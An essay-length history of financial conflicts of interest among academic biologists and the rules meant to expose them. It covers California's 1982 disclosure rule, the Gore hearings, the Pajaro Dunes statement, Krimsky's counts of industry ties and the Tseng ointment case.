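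During the dispute at Davis, the activist law firm California Rural Legal Assistance gave the commission a report accusing several Davis professors of conflicts of interest over their consulting. The commission filed an amendment to its academic exemption on 4 June 1982. The dispute probably helped bring about the amendment, although professors on other campuses had company ties too. The amended rule required anyone with principal responsibility for a research project to disclose their financial interests if a private source funded any part of it.

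The early thresholds for disclosure were low. *Conflict of Interest Policy for Principal Investigator* (Naples, 1986) lists those for the California State University, the state's other large public university system. The requirement covered an investment worth more than $1,000, income of $250 or more in the previous twelve months, and any post as a director, officer, partner, employee or manager. The university's trustees adopted it in January 1985, more than two years after the commission amended its rule.

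A researcher with an interest in the sponsor would normally have had to stay out of the decision to take its money, which could have meant giving up the project. The commission allowed the researcher to go ahead without recusal if an independent committee at the university reviewed the substance of the decision.

At the California State University, the committee had at least three members, including an administrator and someone from another department. It considered whether the research suited the university, whether teaching and research would stay open, whether the scientists could publish freely, and whether the use of facilities was appropriate. It then advised the campus president whether to accept the money and on what conditions. Any member of the public could ask for the disclosure forms and the committee's records.

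The rule still applies, with higher thresholds. Menchaca and Wallace (2005), two lawyers at the Fair Political Practices Commission, told the California State University that the commission had adopted a regulation on 12 May 2005 to codify the researchers' duties. The regulation exempts grants from many non-profit organisations, including the American Cancer Society. Researchers now report investments of $2,000 or more in the sponsor, and income of $500 or more and gifts of $50 or more from it. They sign the disclosure form, Form 700-U, under penalty of perjury, and the commission treats it as a public record.

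At the University of California, a campus official reads each form that shows a financial interest. Under the university's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the official must send the form to a committee if the researcher has a management post with the sponsor, holds at least $10,000 of equity in it, or receives at least $10,000 of income and gifts from it in a year. At UCLA, the committee recommends accepting the sponsor's money, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it, and a vice chancellor makes the final decision.

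The form still leaves out a good deal. Researchers report the value of their investment in one of four bands, and the top band covers everything above $1 million, so a founder's stake of $2 million looks the same as one of $200 million. They report interests in the sponsor, but Valentine's main tie was to Calgene, and the sponsor was Allied. On a plain reading, the rule that followed the Davis dispute might have missed the conflict that caused it. In 1984 the commission added a rule about related companies that might have covered Allied's 20% stake in Calgene, but it dealt with disqualifying officials from decisions.

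### An employer's policy and a state law

| | Harvard's 1981 rule | California's 1982 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a professor reported | Outside activities that might pose a serious conflict | Financial interests in a private sponsor of the professor's research |
| Who decided whether to report | The professor | The state, by fixed thresholds |
| Who could see the report | A confidential faculty committee | University reviewers and the public |
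| Limits on outside work | 20% of working time; executive posts probably unacceptable | None, but a committee had to review the project or the researcher had to stay out of the decision |

Harvard's policy was broader, since it covered a professor's whole working life and could in principle have caught a conflict like Valentine's, but it depended heavily on professors reporting themselves. California's rule was narrower and harder to avoid, and the state as well as the university could act against a professor who failed to report. Its greatest advantage was probably that the forms were public, so a journalist or a rival scientist could check one without trusting the university.

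Neither rule covered what a professor told a government about risk. In its November 1980 editorial, the Crimson had urged Harvard to consider how outside ties affect academics in many activities, including political advising. The current descendant of the 1981 rule is the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Policies Relating to Research and Other Professional Activities*. It defines conflicts of interest in terms of the university's business decisions and a professor's research and teaching, and none of its examples concerns advice to public officials.

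California's wider conflict law treated advisers on a state or local board as decision makers if officials had regularly approved the board's recommendations over a long period without significant changes. This test is sensible because advice that officials nearly always follow is close to a decision. But the law did not cover independent consultants who only gave advice, or federal committees such as the RAC.

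If the 1982 rule had existed when Genentech paid for Herbert Boyer's somatostatin experiment at the University of California, he would have had to report his shares in the company before the university accepted the money. He would not have had to mention them when he testified to the Senate, and a senator who wanted to know about them would have had to ask him or request his disclosure form from the campus.

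## The Gore hearings of 1981 and 1982

Congress had its own reason to fill the gap that the campus rules left, because it took advice from scientists with company ties. Its main inquiry began on 8 June 1981 with a two-day hearing on the commercialisation of academic biomedical research, held by two House subcommittees. Albert Gore, a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, chaired the investigations and oversight subcommittee. Harvard had dropped its company plan seven months earlier, and much of the hearing concerned a newer deal between a Boston hospital and a West German chemical company. Gore mainly wanted to know who would profit from research that American taxpayers had funded.

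### The Hoechst agreement

On 20 May 1981 Hoechst, a maker of chemicals and drugs, announced that it would give Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, $50 million over ten years. The money was for a new department of molecular biology. The executive summary of Massachusetts General Hospital's *Agreement Between MGH and Hoechst A.G* describes the department's purpose as basic research to improve medical care, and not the development of products. Johnson sets out the main terms:

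- Hoechst had the first option on a licence to anything that came out of the work it funded. The two sides would negotiate each licence separately, taking account of how much Hoechst had contributed to that patent.
- Hoechst could not tell the hospital what to study, but it could refuse to pay for particular projects.
- The hospital's scientists could publish when they chose, as long as they told the hospital in advance, and they could collaborate with anyone.
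- Hoechst could send its own people to the hospital for training.

These terms gave neither the hospital nor its scientists shares in Hoechst, so both were more like consultants on a fixed fee than a founder like Herbert Boyer.

Hoechst's $5 million a year was a large sum for the time. Fowler's *University-Industry Research Relationships* cites estimates that industry paid for about $240 million of university research in 1981, or 3.8% of the total, while the federal government paid for 65.1%. Hoechst's funding was therefore equal to about 2% of industry's spending on research at American universities.

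Those proportions help explain Gore's main complaint. He asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream produced by decades of taxpayer funded work". On this view, Hoechst would pay for the last stage of a long process and get the first claim on the results. The licensing terms answered only part of the complaint, because an accountant could work out who had paid for a given project but not how much it depended on thirty years of earlier federal grants.

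Ronald Lamont-Havers, the hospital's director of research, had to defend the deal. Any member of the subcommittee could see, without a disclosure rule, that he was speaking for his employer's contract. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Biotechnology and the Faustian Dilemma*, Gore questioned him hard and then told reporters that the ultimate victims might be American taxpayers, whose money had indirectly supported research that would now benefit foreign investors. One of Gore's aides called this a "technology leak".

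Lamont-Havers thought the congressmen were after publicity. He told an NIH advisory committee that Hoechst mainly wanted up-to-date information and a place to train its best young scientists. He also pointed out that people had similar fears thirty years earlier about federal money, which by 1981 supported 75% of the country's biomedical research. These are reasonable points, but the hospital undercut them by refusing to give Congress the details of the contract, and congressional committee staff began to talk of a subpoena.

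The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the contract at the subcommittee's request and sent Gore a nine-page legal analysis on 16 October 1981. Johnson reports that the agency thought the hospital should be able to keep Hoechst-funded research separate from government-funded research, but expected difficulties where it was unclear whether Hoechst alone had funded the work behind a patent. Such doubt could easily arise, for example if a scientist paid by Hoechst used a cell line that a colleague had developed on an NIH grant.

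The analysis didn't end the dispute. Later that month Gore said that Hoechst had "contemplated the opportunity to leverage public investment at the hospital to its own interest", which a hospital spokesman, Martin Bander, denied, according to The Harvard Crimson's *In Brief* (1981). The two men were partly arguing about different things. Separate accounts could show that Hoechst had not taken the results of a current federal grant, but Gore was also objecting to what the company would gain from public investment already made in the hospital.

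### Where the independence of advice came in

Johnson wrote her brief for members of Congress, and it gives a fair idea of what else they were hearing. The objections she lists include secrecy in laboratories, favouritism towards professors who bring in money, neglect of students, a drift from basic to applied research, and the loss of teachers to better-paid jobs in industry. She gives one paragraph near the end to the objectivity of scientists who speak on public questions, and her only example is the Supreme Court footnote about Walter Gilbert.

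Scientists had different priorities from Gore's, but advice to the government was not a high priority for them either. The Crimson reported that most of them cared less about foreign profits than about whether universities would change their research to suit companies. Fredrickson, the NIH director, asked Lamont-Havers whether industrial support would compromise the quality and independence of the hospital's research. That problem is related to biased advice, but a department can do excellent independent research and still employ people who play down a hazard when Congress asks about it.

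On 18 November 1981 Gore and Don Fuqua, another member of the House science committee, wrote to the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, asking it to draft ethical guidelines. According to Johnson, the subcommittee made a similar request to the National Academy of Sciences. The Clearinghouse on University-Industry Relations, which the association later set up, quotes the letter's warning about scientists changing "from educators to entrepreneurs". The quoted passage also mentions research priorities, the allocation of resources, relations between professors and students, and scientific openness, but not advice to the government.

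Congress was encouraging the kind of deal Gore was investigating. A law passed in December 1980 let universities own inventions made with federal money, so they could offer companies licences in return for support. It took effect on 1 July 1981, three weeks after the hearing. On 29 July the House voted for a tax act that gave companies a 25% credit on 65% of what they paid universities for basic research. Gore's subcommittee would have had trouble persuading the same Congress to restrict ties it had just decided to subsidise.

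### The presidents at Pajaro Dunes

The universities' most prominent response came from a private meeting in late March 1982 at Pajaro Dunes, on the coast near Monterey. Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, invited the heads of Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California. Executives from eleven companies, including Genentech, Eli Lilly and Du Pont, also attended. The participants kept critics out, and after two days they issued a statement of about ten pages. A copy is filed behind a letter by Treibel (1982), a patent officer at the University of Washington, together with a report on the meeting by Philip Hilts of the Washington Post.

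The presidents noted that professors, especially in biotechnology, increasingly owned "significant blocks of stock", helped to start companies or even took on executive jobs. They wrote that conflicts of interest could arise when public funding, private consulting and equity came together in a professor's own area of research. But they set no limit on professors' shareholdings and did not call for professors to report them. They made "no effort to specify the proper rules", since these were "a matter internal to each university".

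They were more definite about equity held by the university itself. They advised against investing in a professor's company unless the university was convinced that it had enough safeguards. They mainly feared favouritism, a concern that had helped to defeat the Harvard plan of Derek Bok, one of the five presidents.

The presidents also considered professors' shares in their advice on patents. If a professor had helped develop a technology and had a major financial interest in a company that wanted to use it, the university should ordinarily grant that company only a non-exclusive licence, so that competitors could use the technology too. The presidents allowed exceptions, for instance when a company had unique skills. This is the closest the statement comes to a working rule on equity. It would reduce what the shares could earn from the university's patents, but it would not apply to the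 advice a professor who held shares gave a government about safety.

The presidents also left each campus to decide how to check its research contracts. They suggested publishing the relevant terms or having a faculty committee review them, and insisted only that every university find some effective method. They wanted universities to publicise their conflict of interest rules, professors to tell companies about those rules, and companies to ask for copies before hiring consultants.

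One of the presidents' aims was to protect the university as a "credible and impartial resource". They did not explain how it could remain one if its experts owned shares in the companies they were discussing, or say whether those experts should declare the shares when they gave evidence to the government.

Critics noticed the omission at once. Al Meyerhoff, who led a coalition of labour, environmental and consumer groups, told the Post that much of the document was "window dressing". He was surprised that the participants had met for two days without directly addressing conflict of interest rules or public disclosure of researchers' company ties. Kennedy replied in effect that the meeting was never meant to make policy. Nobody had voted, and any participant could disown any part of the statement. Joseph reported that the chairman of Harvard's department of cellular and molecular biology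 thought the guidelines were so vague that they showed only that administrators and industry were avoiding firm commitments.

Meyerhoff made the stronger argument, at least on disclosure. Universities with different traditions might need different limits on consulting or executive posts, but it is hard to see why a professor's shares should be public at Berkeley and private at Stanford. The presidents also had a reason to oppose strict rules on company ties, because such rules could have made it harder to get money from industry. They wrote that universities were "particularly hard-pressed financially" and saw industry as a way to replace some lost federal support.

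### Gore's argument for neutral advisers

The two House subcommittees returned to the subject on 16 and 17 June 1982. The House Committee on Science and Technology published the record as *University/industry cooperation in biotechnology* (1982). Gore later recalled that distinguished scientists had told his subcommittee that agreements with companies could jeopardise institutions' research priorities and put great strain on the tradition of openness. These concerns were still mostly about effects within universities.

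Gore made his clearest case for neutral advice in a speech in Philadelphia in December 1982. He told more than 450 people from universities and companies that Congress "must have a reasonably neutral source of advice" on recombinant DNA. In 1981 he had complained to reporters about taxpayers and foreign investors, but now he put the need for advice first. The Harvard Crimson's *Tackling 'Technology Transfer'* printed excerpts from the speech.

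He argued that Congress depended on experts. It was still the main funder of the research and had to decide what to do about the consequences, which its members could not assess without help. Gore had just held three days of hearings on human genetic engineering and had concluded that the country's political, social and educational institutions were unprepared for it.

The most important people to hear from were those Gore called "the best minds at universities and other research institutions". He did not say how many there were, but the pool was clearly small because the technique was less than ten years old.

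Finally, Gore thought it would be disastrous if those scientists all ended up on the payrolls of companies with "financial stakes in the outcome of the policy debates". He added that it would be just as troublesome if Congress found neutral scientists but their universities' contracts prevented them from discussing their work.

The word "all" matters here. Suppose Congress asks ten biologists whether a new kind of experiment is safe, and three of them own shares in companies that want to do it. Members can compare their answers with those of the other seven. If all ten own such shares, a disclosure rule will reveal the conflicts but will not give Congress a witness without one. The government's lawyers in 1980 had asked whether the Supreme Court should believe Gilbert, whereas Gore was asking whether Congress could find a witness without a conflict.

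One possible objection is that biologists with company ties did not all have the same interest. Genentech's experience with insulin suggested that a rule could hurt one firm and help another, so scientists tied to rival companies might expose each other's bias. That probably works for narrow technical rules, but it works much less well for the broad question of whether the government should regulate the industry strictly, because most of the companies were likely to agree on that.

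Hilts had reported from Pajaro Dunes that virtually all the top university researchers in genetic engineering were already paid consultants to one or more of over a hundred companies. If Hilts was right, Gore's third step was close to true when Gore spoke, which weakens the other objection, that he was describing something that had not happened. But Hilts gave no figures, and he was describing consultants rather than shareholders.

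Gore also worried about the effect on public trust. He said that when scientists announced a breakthrough, people now had to wonder whether it was real or had been announced to boost a share offering. His preferred remedy was more public funding for research, which would have made universities less dependent on companies but done little about a professor who already owned a founder's stake. He also thought the government should not be afraid to act "when warranted", but he did not propose a rule on scientists' shares.

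### Why Congress left the matter to universities

Congress passed no law on scientists' equity after the hearings. The bills that Johnson listed in July 1982 dealt with patents, small businesses and research institutes. In the most relevant one, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, proposed asking the Institute of Medicine to report on how commercialisation affected biomedical research. Seven years later, when another House subcommittee held hearings on conflicts of interest, the NIH was still planning a code of ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NIH to Draft Researchers’ Code of Ethics*.

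In the summer of 1981 one of Gore's aides told the Crimson that there had "never been an indication that Congress would intervene directly", and that Congress would only encourage universities to keep track of what they were getting into. Among those who wanted to leave the matter to universities, the Pajaro Dunes presidents argued that different rules might suit different institutions. Lamont-Havers saw no benefit in congressional "interference" and thought that Congress had already muddled the facts about Hoechst. University groups had made a similar case since 1964, when the American Association of University Professors and the American Council on Education jointly declared that people within universities were the best judges of how to protect research and academic freedom.

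Doris Merritt, an NIH official and former dean, thought that universities had a remarkable record of regulating themselves, and that the public and the government might have to trust university leaders because they lacked the knowledge to do otherwise. Gore concluded from the same lack of knowledge that the government had all the more reason to find out what experts owned, since it could not check what they told it.

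The Association of American Universities answered Gore and Fuqua's letter in 1983. Its committee decided that uniform guidelines appeared unnecessary and that universities would gain more from sharing information, so in September the association opened the Clearinghouse. The following spring the Clearinghouse asked 56 universities for their policies. Of the 51 that replied, 46 had written rules on conflicts of interest, most of them revised in the previous five years.

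The rules on equity were looser. Only 21 of the universities had a specific policy on professors who owned or helped to manage companies, and none banned it. They generally treated it as a potential conflict that the professor should disclose and a dean should approve. One went further and did not normally let professors take research money from a company in which they held significant equity. Several state universities capped the stake a professor could hold in a company that did business with the university.

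Universities also differed over who had to raise a possible conflict. At 19, professors reported an arrangement only if they thought it might be a problem, much as under Harvard's 1981 rule. Another 26 asked every professor with sponsored research for a report, or required approval before the work began. Even under the second method, professors disclosed their shares to the university and not to Congress.

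The arguments for self-regulation were fairly strong on matters universities knew best, such as teaching loads, laboratory space and the supervision of students, but much weaker on advice to the government. Universities had no special knowledge of what a congressional committee needed to hear, and slanted testimony did them little harm. Congress could have required scientists to declare their shares before testifying without regulating how universities ran their laboratories.

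## Counting the scientists with company ties

Gore feared that Congress would run out of neutral experts on recombinant DNA, but nobody had counted the biologists with company ties. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University spent a year trying to count them and published preliminary results in the May/June 1985 issue of Science for the People.

Krimsky had already taken sides in the safety debate. He sat on the Cambridge residents' board in 1976 and on the RAC from 1979 to 1981, as his colleague Stuart Newman recalls in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembrances of Sheldon Krimsky (1941-2022)* (2022). On the RAC he voted against a proposal to grow tumour virus DNA in *E. coli*, and the NIH did not appoint him to a second term. He also helped to run the Council for Responsible Genetics, a group critical of the industry. His involvement is a reason to check his figures carefully, which is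 easier because many of them came from documents that companies had made public.

### The 1985 count

Krimsky called an academic "dual-affiliated" if they met at least one of four conditions: a seat on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board, a long-term consultancy, substantial equity, or a management post. He gave no figure for "substantial". He drew up a list of 292 firms and read the prospectuses and financial reports of 82, mainly the largest and most active ones that sold shares to the public. The trade press supplied more names. He then compared his list with the membership of the National Academy of Sciences, whose members are among the country's most eminent scientists, and with the names of people who advised federal agencies or reviewed grants for them. He found:

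- 393 academics on company advisory boards.
- 71 members of the Academy among them. They amounted to about 25% of the four Academy sections closest to biotechnology, which were biochemistry, cellular and developmental biology, genetics, and medical sciences.
- 48 who had served on an NIH advisory committee or study panel between 1982 and 1984.
- 236 who had reviewed grant proposals by mail for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and 19 who had done so for the Department of Agriculture.

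The printed numbers do not all agree, though the errors don't change the overall picture much. Krimsky gives the total number of firms as 212 in one place and 292 in others. The correct total appears to be 292, which is the sum of his 103 public firms, 119 private firms and 70 of unknown status. He gives the number he reviewed as both 82 and 50, but only 82 fits his statement that he had covered 28% of the list. Some percentages are also wrong. For example, 236 is 60% of 393, but the table has 64.9%. He may have calculated some of them from an earlier version of the list.

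The missing private firms are a bigger problem. Private companies did not have to disclose their advisers or shareholders, so Krimsky could easily miss a professor who had just founded one and owned a large part of it. He thought that more than 50% of Academy members in some sections could turn out to have ties once he had covered the remaining firms. That estimate may be too high, because he had started with the biggest companies, which could probably attract the most famous advisers, and because one scientist could advise several firms.

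Krimsky published an enlarged study with James Ennis and Robert Weissman in 1991. They found that at least 37% of the Academy's members in biomedical science and genetics had formal ties to the biotechnology industry in 1988. That share was large, but most members had no known tie, so Gore's worst case, in which all the best scientists worked for companies, had not come true. The Washington Post's 1982 claim that virtually all the top genetic engineers were consultants could still have been correct, because the Academy's sections included many people who had never worked with recombinant DNA.

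Krimsky's figures for the NSF are more reassuring. Only 2 of the 90 scientists on five of its biology panels in 1983 were on his list. He wondered whether the agency's conflict of interest rules had kept out others on the list. If so, the NSF applied those rules and still filled nearly all the seats with people who had no known company tie. But judging grant proposals in cell biology is a different task from judging the hazards of a new technique.

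These counts don't measure share ownership very well. Krimsky did not report how many of the 393 held shares, or how many of the 48 on NIH committees had advised on safety rather than on grants. An adviser with a small annual fee and a founder with $5 million of shares each counted as one dual-affiliated scientist.

### Whether a tie makes a better adviser

Krimsky was partly replying to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had suggested in its chapter *University/Industry Relationships* (1984) that industry ties could make an expert more objective. The passage was about consulting, so the agency was defending people who earned fees. It did not consider whether the argument also held for someone with a founder's stake.

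The agency's evidence that company ties did little harm was thin. Its contractors interviewed administrators, professors and graduate students at six universities, and representatives of 15 companies. Nearly 85% of those who answered thought the ties had not affected how university research was done. The agency acknowledged that the sample was not statistically representative. Many of those interviewed also had an interest in giving that answer, and the question was about research, not testimony to a government.

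It also pointed out that professors who consult publish more than those who do not, but said this might be "a chicken and egg situation", since companies may hire people who are already productive. In *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology*, Blumenthal, Gluck, Louis and colleagues (1986) found that biotechnology professors with industry money patented and earned more than colleagues without it, and were much more likely to report that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. Blumenthal and colleagues also did not think their data could show that the money caused these differences.

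Krimsky's answer, that industry experience helps only without a financial interest, is also practical, because the two can be separated. A scientist who advised a company for five years and then sold all their shares would still know how the company scales up a fermentation tank. Scientists who divested would therefore keep most of what the Office of Technology Assessment valued, at least until their knowledge went out of date.

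### The questions a field stops asking

Krimsky worried mainly that if enough people in a field had company ties, researchers there would gradually stop asking questions that might embarrass the companies, "without conspiracy or malice" and without anyone having to give false advice.

He had supervised a study of how chemicals contaminated a town's water supply, a case that involved a multinational company. He wrote that if the company had been funding him, he would never have thought of doing the study. When it was finished, a vice president of the company visited the president of Tufts and asked him to suppress the study or dissociate the university from it, but the university did neither.

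His main example of a whole field with this problem was petroleum engineering. In 1969 a Union Oil well leaked a huge amount of oil into the Santa Barbara Channel, and California sued Union and three other oil companies for half a billion dollars. The state's chief deputy attorney general complained publicly that experts at state and private universities had refused to testify. According to state officials, petroleum engineers at Santa Barbara, Berkeley and the University of Southern California indicated they did not want to risk losing industry grants and consulting work.

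Krimsky thought the engineers were probably right not to testify, since their ties would have cast doubt on what they said. Recusing themselves in this way would have been a sensible safeguard if only one engineer had a conflict, but when nearly everyone in a field has the same conflict, it leaves the government without an expert. Disclosure would not have helped California much either, because the engineers would not testify.

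The case is good evidence that a government can run short of willing experts, but it differs from the recombinant DNA debate in two ways. The engineers feared losing fees and grants, and Krimsky does not mention shares. The case was also a lawsuit against the companies that paid them, a much more hostile setting than a safety committee. Biologists with company ties were willing to advise on recombinant DNA, so the government was more likely to get slanted advice than none.

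A company can also keep a hazard hidden even after an expert has studied it. In the 1950s a clinical professor at the University of California, San Francisco, tested the pesticide DBCP for Shell and found that it severely damaged the testicles of laboratory animals. A brief abstract appeared in 1956, but the full results did not come out until 1961, six years after the pesticide was approved for sale. In the late 1970s, workers at a DBCP plant turned out to have an unusually high rate of infertility. The chairman of a state panel complained that when a scientist had worked for both Shell and the university for thirty years, it was hard to tell where his advocacy ended and his duty as an objective professor began.

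Besides disclosure, Krimsky proposed rewarding scientists who stayed independent by giving them preference for prestigious commissions and competitive grants. This would have been one of the few safeguards meant to increase the number of neutral scientists rather than to check individual advisers. But a committee that preferred independent scientists might have had to turn down the person who knew most. The problem remained in 2001, when the Academy set up a panel on human cloning. National Journal reported that its members were all top-flight scientists, but that many were also company directors or patent holders.

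### Financial interests behind published papers

A study that Krimsky and three colleagues published in 1996 gave a better idea of how common financial interests were among active researchers. They took 789 articles that 14 scientific and medical journals had published in 1992 and looked at the 1,105 first and last authors from Massachusetts institutions. They counted an author as having a financial interest if the author sat on a biotechnology company's advisory board, was named as an inventor on a closely related patent or application, or was an officer, director or major shareholder of a company in the field.

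By this test, 267 of the articles (34%) had at least one lead author with a financial interest. Only 15% of the authors had one, as Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind* explained, because some of them published several papers. About a fifth of the articles had a lead author with an advisory board seat, and about a fifth had one with a patent. Only 7% had a lead author who was an officer, director or major shareholder, and a major shareholder had to own at least 10% of the company. A professor with a $5 million stake in a $100 million company would not have qualified. The researchers had no data on ordinary shareholdings or consulting and left them out, so 34% is probably an underestimate for Massachusetts. It may be too high for the whole country, since Massachusetts had an unusual concentration of biomedical research.

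Such counts depend heavily on how ties are defined. Elizabeth Boyd and Lisa Bero looked only at ties between scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, and the sponsors of their own research. According to Scientific American's *Academic Credibility vs. Industry Cash*, they found such ties among nearly 8% of the scientists in 1999, almost twice as many as twelve years earlier.

Kreeger's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support* reported that virtually none of the 1992 articles disclosed their authors' company ties. Only two of the 14 journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Science*, required authors to disclose anything that year, so most authors had broken no rule.

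The journal Nature responded in February 1997 with an editorial against what it called "financial correctness". Its editors assumed that virtually every good paper on biotechnology from the east and west coasts of the United States had an author with a financial interest, and asked "but what of it?" They argued that these interests did not in principle affect the measurements and conclusions, and noted that Krimsky's team had not shown any of the work to be fraudulent. Krimsky thought it naive to suppose that science operates outside a social context.

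He pointed to a 1996 trial that found zinc lozenges shortened colds. One of its authors, Michael Macknin of the Cleveland Clinic Foundation, had reportedly bought shares in the company that made the lozenges before the article came out. The share price soared, and he sold some of them for a profit of $145,000. The journal's editors knew about the investment, but its readers did not. Readers deciding how much to trust the result would surely have wanted to know, though the investment does not show that the result was wrong.

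Nature's defence is stronger for laboratory measurements than for advice on risk, where there is often no experiment to repeat.

### Whether ties predict conclusions

Some researchers have tested whether people with company ties reach different conclusions. Krimsky (2003), in *Science on Trial*, describes one of the clearest results, from a Canadian team that studied the debate over the safety of calcium channel antagonists, a class of drugs for high blood pressure. The team sorted people who had written articles in 1995 and 1996 by their position on the drugs, then asked them about their finances. Of the supporters, 96% had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critics.

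Each percentage is the share of a group that had ties, so it can't be read as the share of scientists with ties who supported the drugs. If the three groups had been the same size, about half of the authors with ties would have supported the drugs, compared with about 4% of those without. Still, more than a third of the critics had ties.

The evidence on genetically modified crops is closer to the recombinant DNA debate. Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 studies of the health risks or nutritional value of genetically modified products. Studies with an author who worked for the industry were much more likely to favour the products, but industry funding alone was not significantly linked to the results. Guillemaud and colleagues (2016) examined 672 papers on how well insect-resistant crops work and how long they stay effective. About 40% of the papers had a conflict of interest, and these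 reached conclusions favourable to the companies about 50% more often than the rest (60% of the time instead of 40%, for example).

These studies mostly dealt with jobs and research money, so they are only indirect evidence about shares. They also cannot show that the ties changed anyone's mind, because companies choose whom to hire and what to fund. Suppose that 50 of 100 scientists think a crop is safe and 50 have doubts, and that a company hires 20 of those who think it safe. All 20 scientists with ties will then favour the crop, compared with 30 of the other 80, or 38%, even though nobody has changed their opinion. A company may also pay for studies of products it already expects to do well.

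If selection explains the whole correlation, the scientists are honest, but a panel of the 20 with ties would still tell a government unanimously that the crop is safe, when the field is evenly split. Making them sell their shares would not help, because they held the same opinion before they owned any. The government would need to appoint people with a wider range of views. If owning shares does shift people's opinions, selling them could help, but we cannot tell from these correlations which explanation is right.

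### The National Academies' crop panel

In May 2016 the National Academies published a report on genetically engineered crops and stated that they had found no conflicts of interest among the 20 members of the panel that wrote it. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study*, checked this against published papers, CVs, news reports and patent records. They found that six of the 20 had at least one financial conflict. Five had received research funding from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four had both. They did not find any panel members who held equity.

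The disagreement was partly about definitions. The Academies counted only current interests, and shareholdings only above $10,000. Krimsky and Schwab went back to 2012, almost three years before the panel began work, and set no minimum. But they argued that five of the six members had patents or company funding while they served, and so appeared to have conflicts even by the Academies' standard. Such conflicts matter legally because, since 1997, federal agencies have not been allowed to use the advice of an Academies panel with a conflicted member unless the Academies disclose the conflict and decide it is unavoidable.

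The Academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict of interest policy, and that Krimsky and Schwab were unfair to apply their own idea of a conflict instead. In 2006, a consumer group had reported that about a fifth of the scientists on the panels it examined had direct ties to industry. The Academies' executive officer, William Colglazier, also rejected those findings, calling them "wrong and misleading", according to *National Academies Fail to Avoid Conflicts of Interest on Scientific Panels*. The 2017 reply would be more convincing if outsiders could check it, but panel members' disclosure forms are confidential.

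Krimsky and Schwab declared interests of their own. Krimsky was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against genetically engineered crops. Some of the conflicts they counted also look fairly weak. A university or research foundation owned most of the patents they listed, so the scientist might have received only a share of any royalties. One member's conflict was that the Scotts Company had helped to pay for a 2012 paper. The paper reported that engineered grass growing wild had crossed with another kind of grass, a result that a company selling such grass is unlikely to have wanted.

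The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle wrote in *Conflicts of interest among National Academies’ GMO committee members* (2017) that company ties are known to influence the opinions of advisory committee members. Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether that had happened on this committee. They did not compare what the six members said with what the other 14 said, or look for passages the six had changed.

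Krimsky and Schwab found no ties for the other 14 members, so the Academies still assembled a mostly independent panel. But all six members with ties were plant scientists, while the other 14 included sociologists, lawyers and an economist. The panel relied heavily on people who had patents or company money for advice on how altering a plant's genes affects the plant.

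## The federal disclosure rule, from a failed ban to 2011

Krimsky could count only the ties that were public. From 1995, a federal rule required researchers with grants from the NIH and its sister agencies to report their shares to their universities. The NIH's first proposal, in 1989, was much stricter and would have barred many of them from owning the shares.

### An eye ointment and the Weiss hearings

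Scheffer Tseng was an ophthalmology fellow at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard teaching hospital. In 1985 he published several articles reporting that a vitamin A ointment relieved a chronic dry eye condition. According to Reason's *Ties That Bind* (2007), he then rushed to found a company, Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, to sell the ointment. Later research found that it worked no better than a placebo.

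The Boston Globe first reported the story in October 1988. *Interesting Conflicts* (1988), an angry student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, repeated the Globe's main allegations that Tseng had illegally given the drug to almost 300 patients, written misleading reports of its effectiveness and held a stake in Spectra valued at $3.4 million. It also repeated the allegation that his supervisor, Kenneth Kenyon, held $340,000 of the stock. The following month, The Harvard Crimson (1988) reported that Tseng and his family had earned more than $1 million from their shares.

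A favourable article could raise Spectra's share price at once, and Tseng could sell before anyone else tested the result. The supervisor's shares made this worse, because a person well placed to check the work would also gain if the price rose. Daniel Tosteson, the dean of Harvard Medical School, admitted that the research had gone ahead "without sufficient safeguards to protect against potential bias".

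Reason, a magazine sceptical of regulation, points out that the ointment harmed nobody and that critics of the drug industry keep citing the same handful of cases. Both points are fair, but the lack of harm was partly luck. *Hospital faulted for dry eye study* (1989), a news item in Science, reports that in February 1989 the NIH said the hospital had run the study improperly and demanded a review of the patients.

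Ted Weiss, a Democratic congressman from New York, was already investigating when the Globe's story appeared. A few weeks earlier, on 29 September 1988, a subcommittee he chaired had held a hearing titled *Federal response to misconduct in science* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1989). He held more hearings in 1989. He told Mervis, in *Ted Weiss Urges Science To Clean Up Its Act*, that his main concern was accountability, and complained that the NIH left too much to the institutions it funded.

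The full House Committee on Government Operations published its conclusions in *Are Scientific Misconduct and Conflicts of Interest Hazardous to Our Health?* (1990). One case concerned Retin-A, a skin cream made by Ortho. An author of a 1988 article on its use against sun-damaged skin had received $253,120 in research grants from Ortho in the year before publication and $689,750 in the year after, according to the Pink Sheet's *Retin-A Researcher Funding From Ortho Questioned by Rep. Weiss (D-NY)*. The conflict of interest came from grants rather than shares, and nothing in the case amounts to fraud.

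David Korn, then dean of Stanford's medical school, later complained that the report fixed in people's minds the idea that financial conflicts lead to misconduct. He has a point. Tseng's case was memorable because it involved both, but it was a poor guide to how often shares alone distort research.

### The ban of September 1989

The NIH also had its own reason to act, because disclosure in journals had caused it some embarrassment. In 1984, according to Krimsky, the New England Journal of Medicine became the first leading medical journal to require research authors to disclose their company ties. Its editor, Relman (1984), wrote in *Dealing with conflicts of interest* that such ties were old but had become more pervasive and complex. George Galasso, an NIH official, told BioWorld about an article on tPA, a clot-dissolving treatment that Genentech sold. According to its footnotes, the NIH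 had supported the research and 60% of the authors owned stock in the company.

Galasso thought the authors were right to declare their shares, but he worried that a doctor in Iowa would read the footnote and wait for someone else to test the drug. Taxpayers would then have paid for a trial whose results doctors did not trust. James Wyngaarden, the NIH's director, told Weiss's subcommittee in June 1989 that the agency would write guidelines.

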